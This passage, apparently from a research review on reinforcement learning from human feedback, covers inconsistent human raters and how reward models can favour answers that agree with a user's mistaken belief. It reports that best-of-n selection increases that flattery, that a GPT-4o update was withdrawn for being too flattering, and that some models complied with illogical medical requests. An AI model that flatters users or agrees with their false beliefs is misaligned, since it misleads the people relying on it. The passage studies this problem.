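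Detailed marking schemes did badly in *JudgmentBench*, although they are an obvious remedy. When people scored answers against a list of criteria, their scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.91 when they chose between answers. Quick overall judgements can contain information about quality as well as a bias towards length.

Some ratings contain little information of any kind. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. In a larger analysis, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a collection of judgements about harm, which reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,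 2026). The choice of raters can therefore substantially change what a model learns, though this result doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

Agreement with the user is the cue that matters most for the use of context, because the user's belief is part of the context. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026; a different Shapira) tested whether reward models favor agreement when the user is wrong. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

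The researchers then had a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on the large minority of prompts where agreement scored higher, and correct the user more often on the rest. The reward models were public, and the researchers had instructed the language model to agree or disagree, so the percentages may not hold for commercial assistants.

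Commercial models have had the problem too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites research in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

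Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example about Sydney, a penalty of one point would cancel the reward for agreeing and return the model to agreeing 20% of the time, which is no better than before the training. The penalty also requires a way to tell that the user is wrong, and a developer who has one could reward the model for saying "Canberra", regardless of what the raters prefer.
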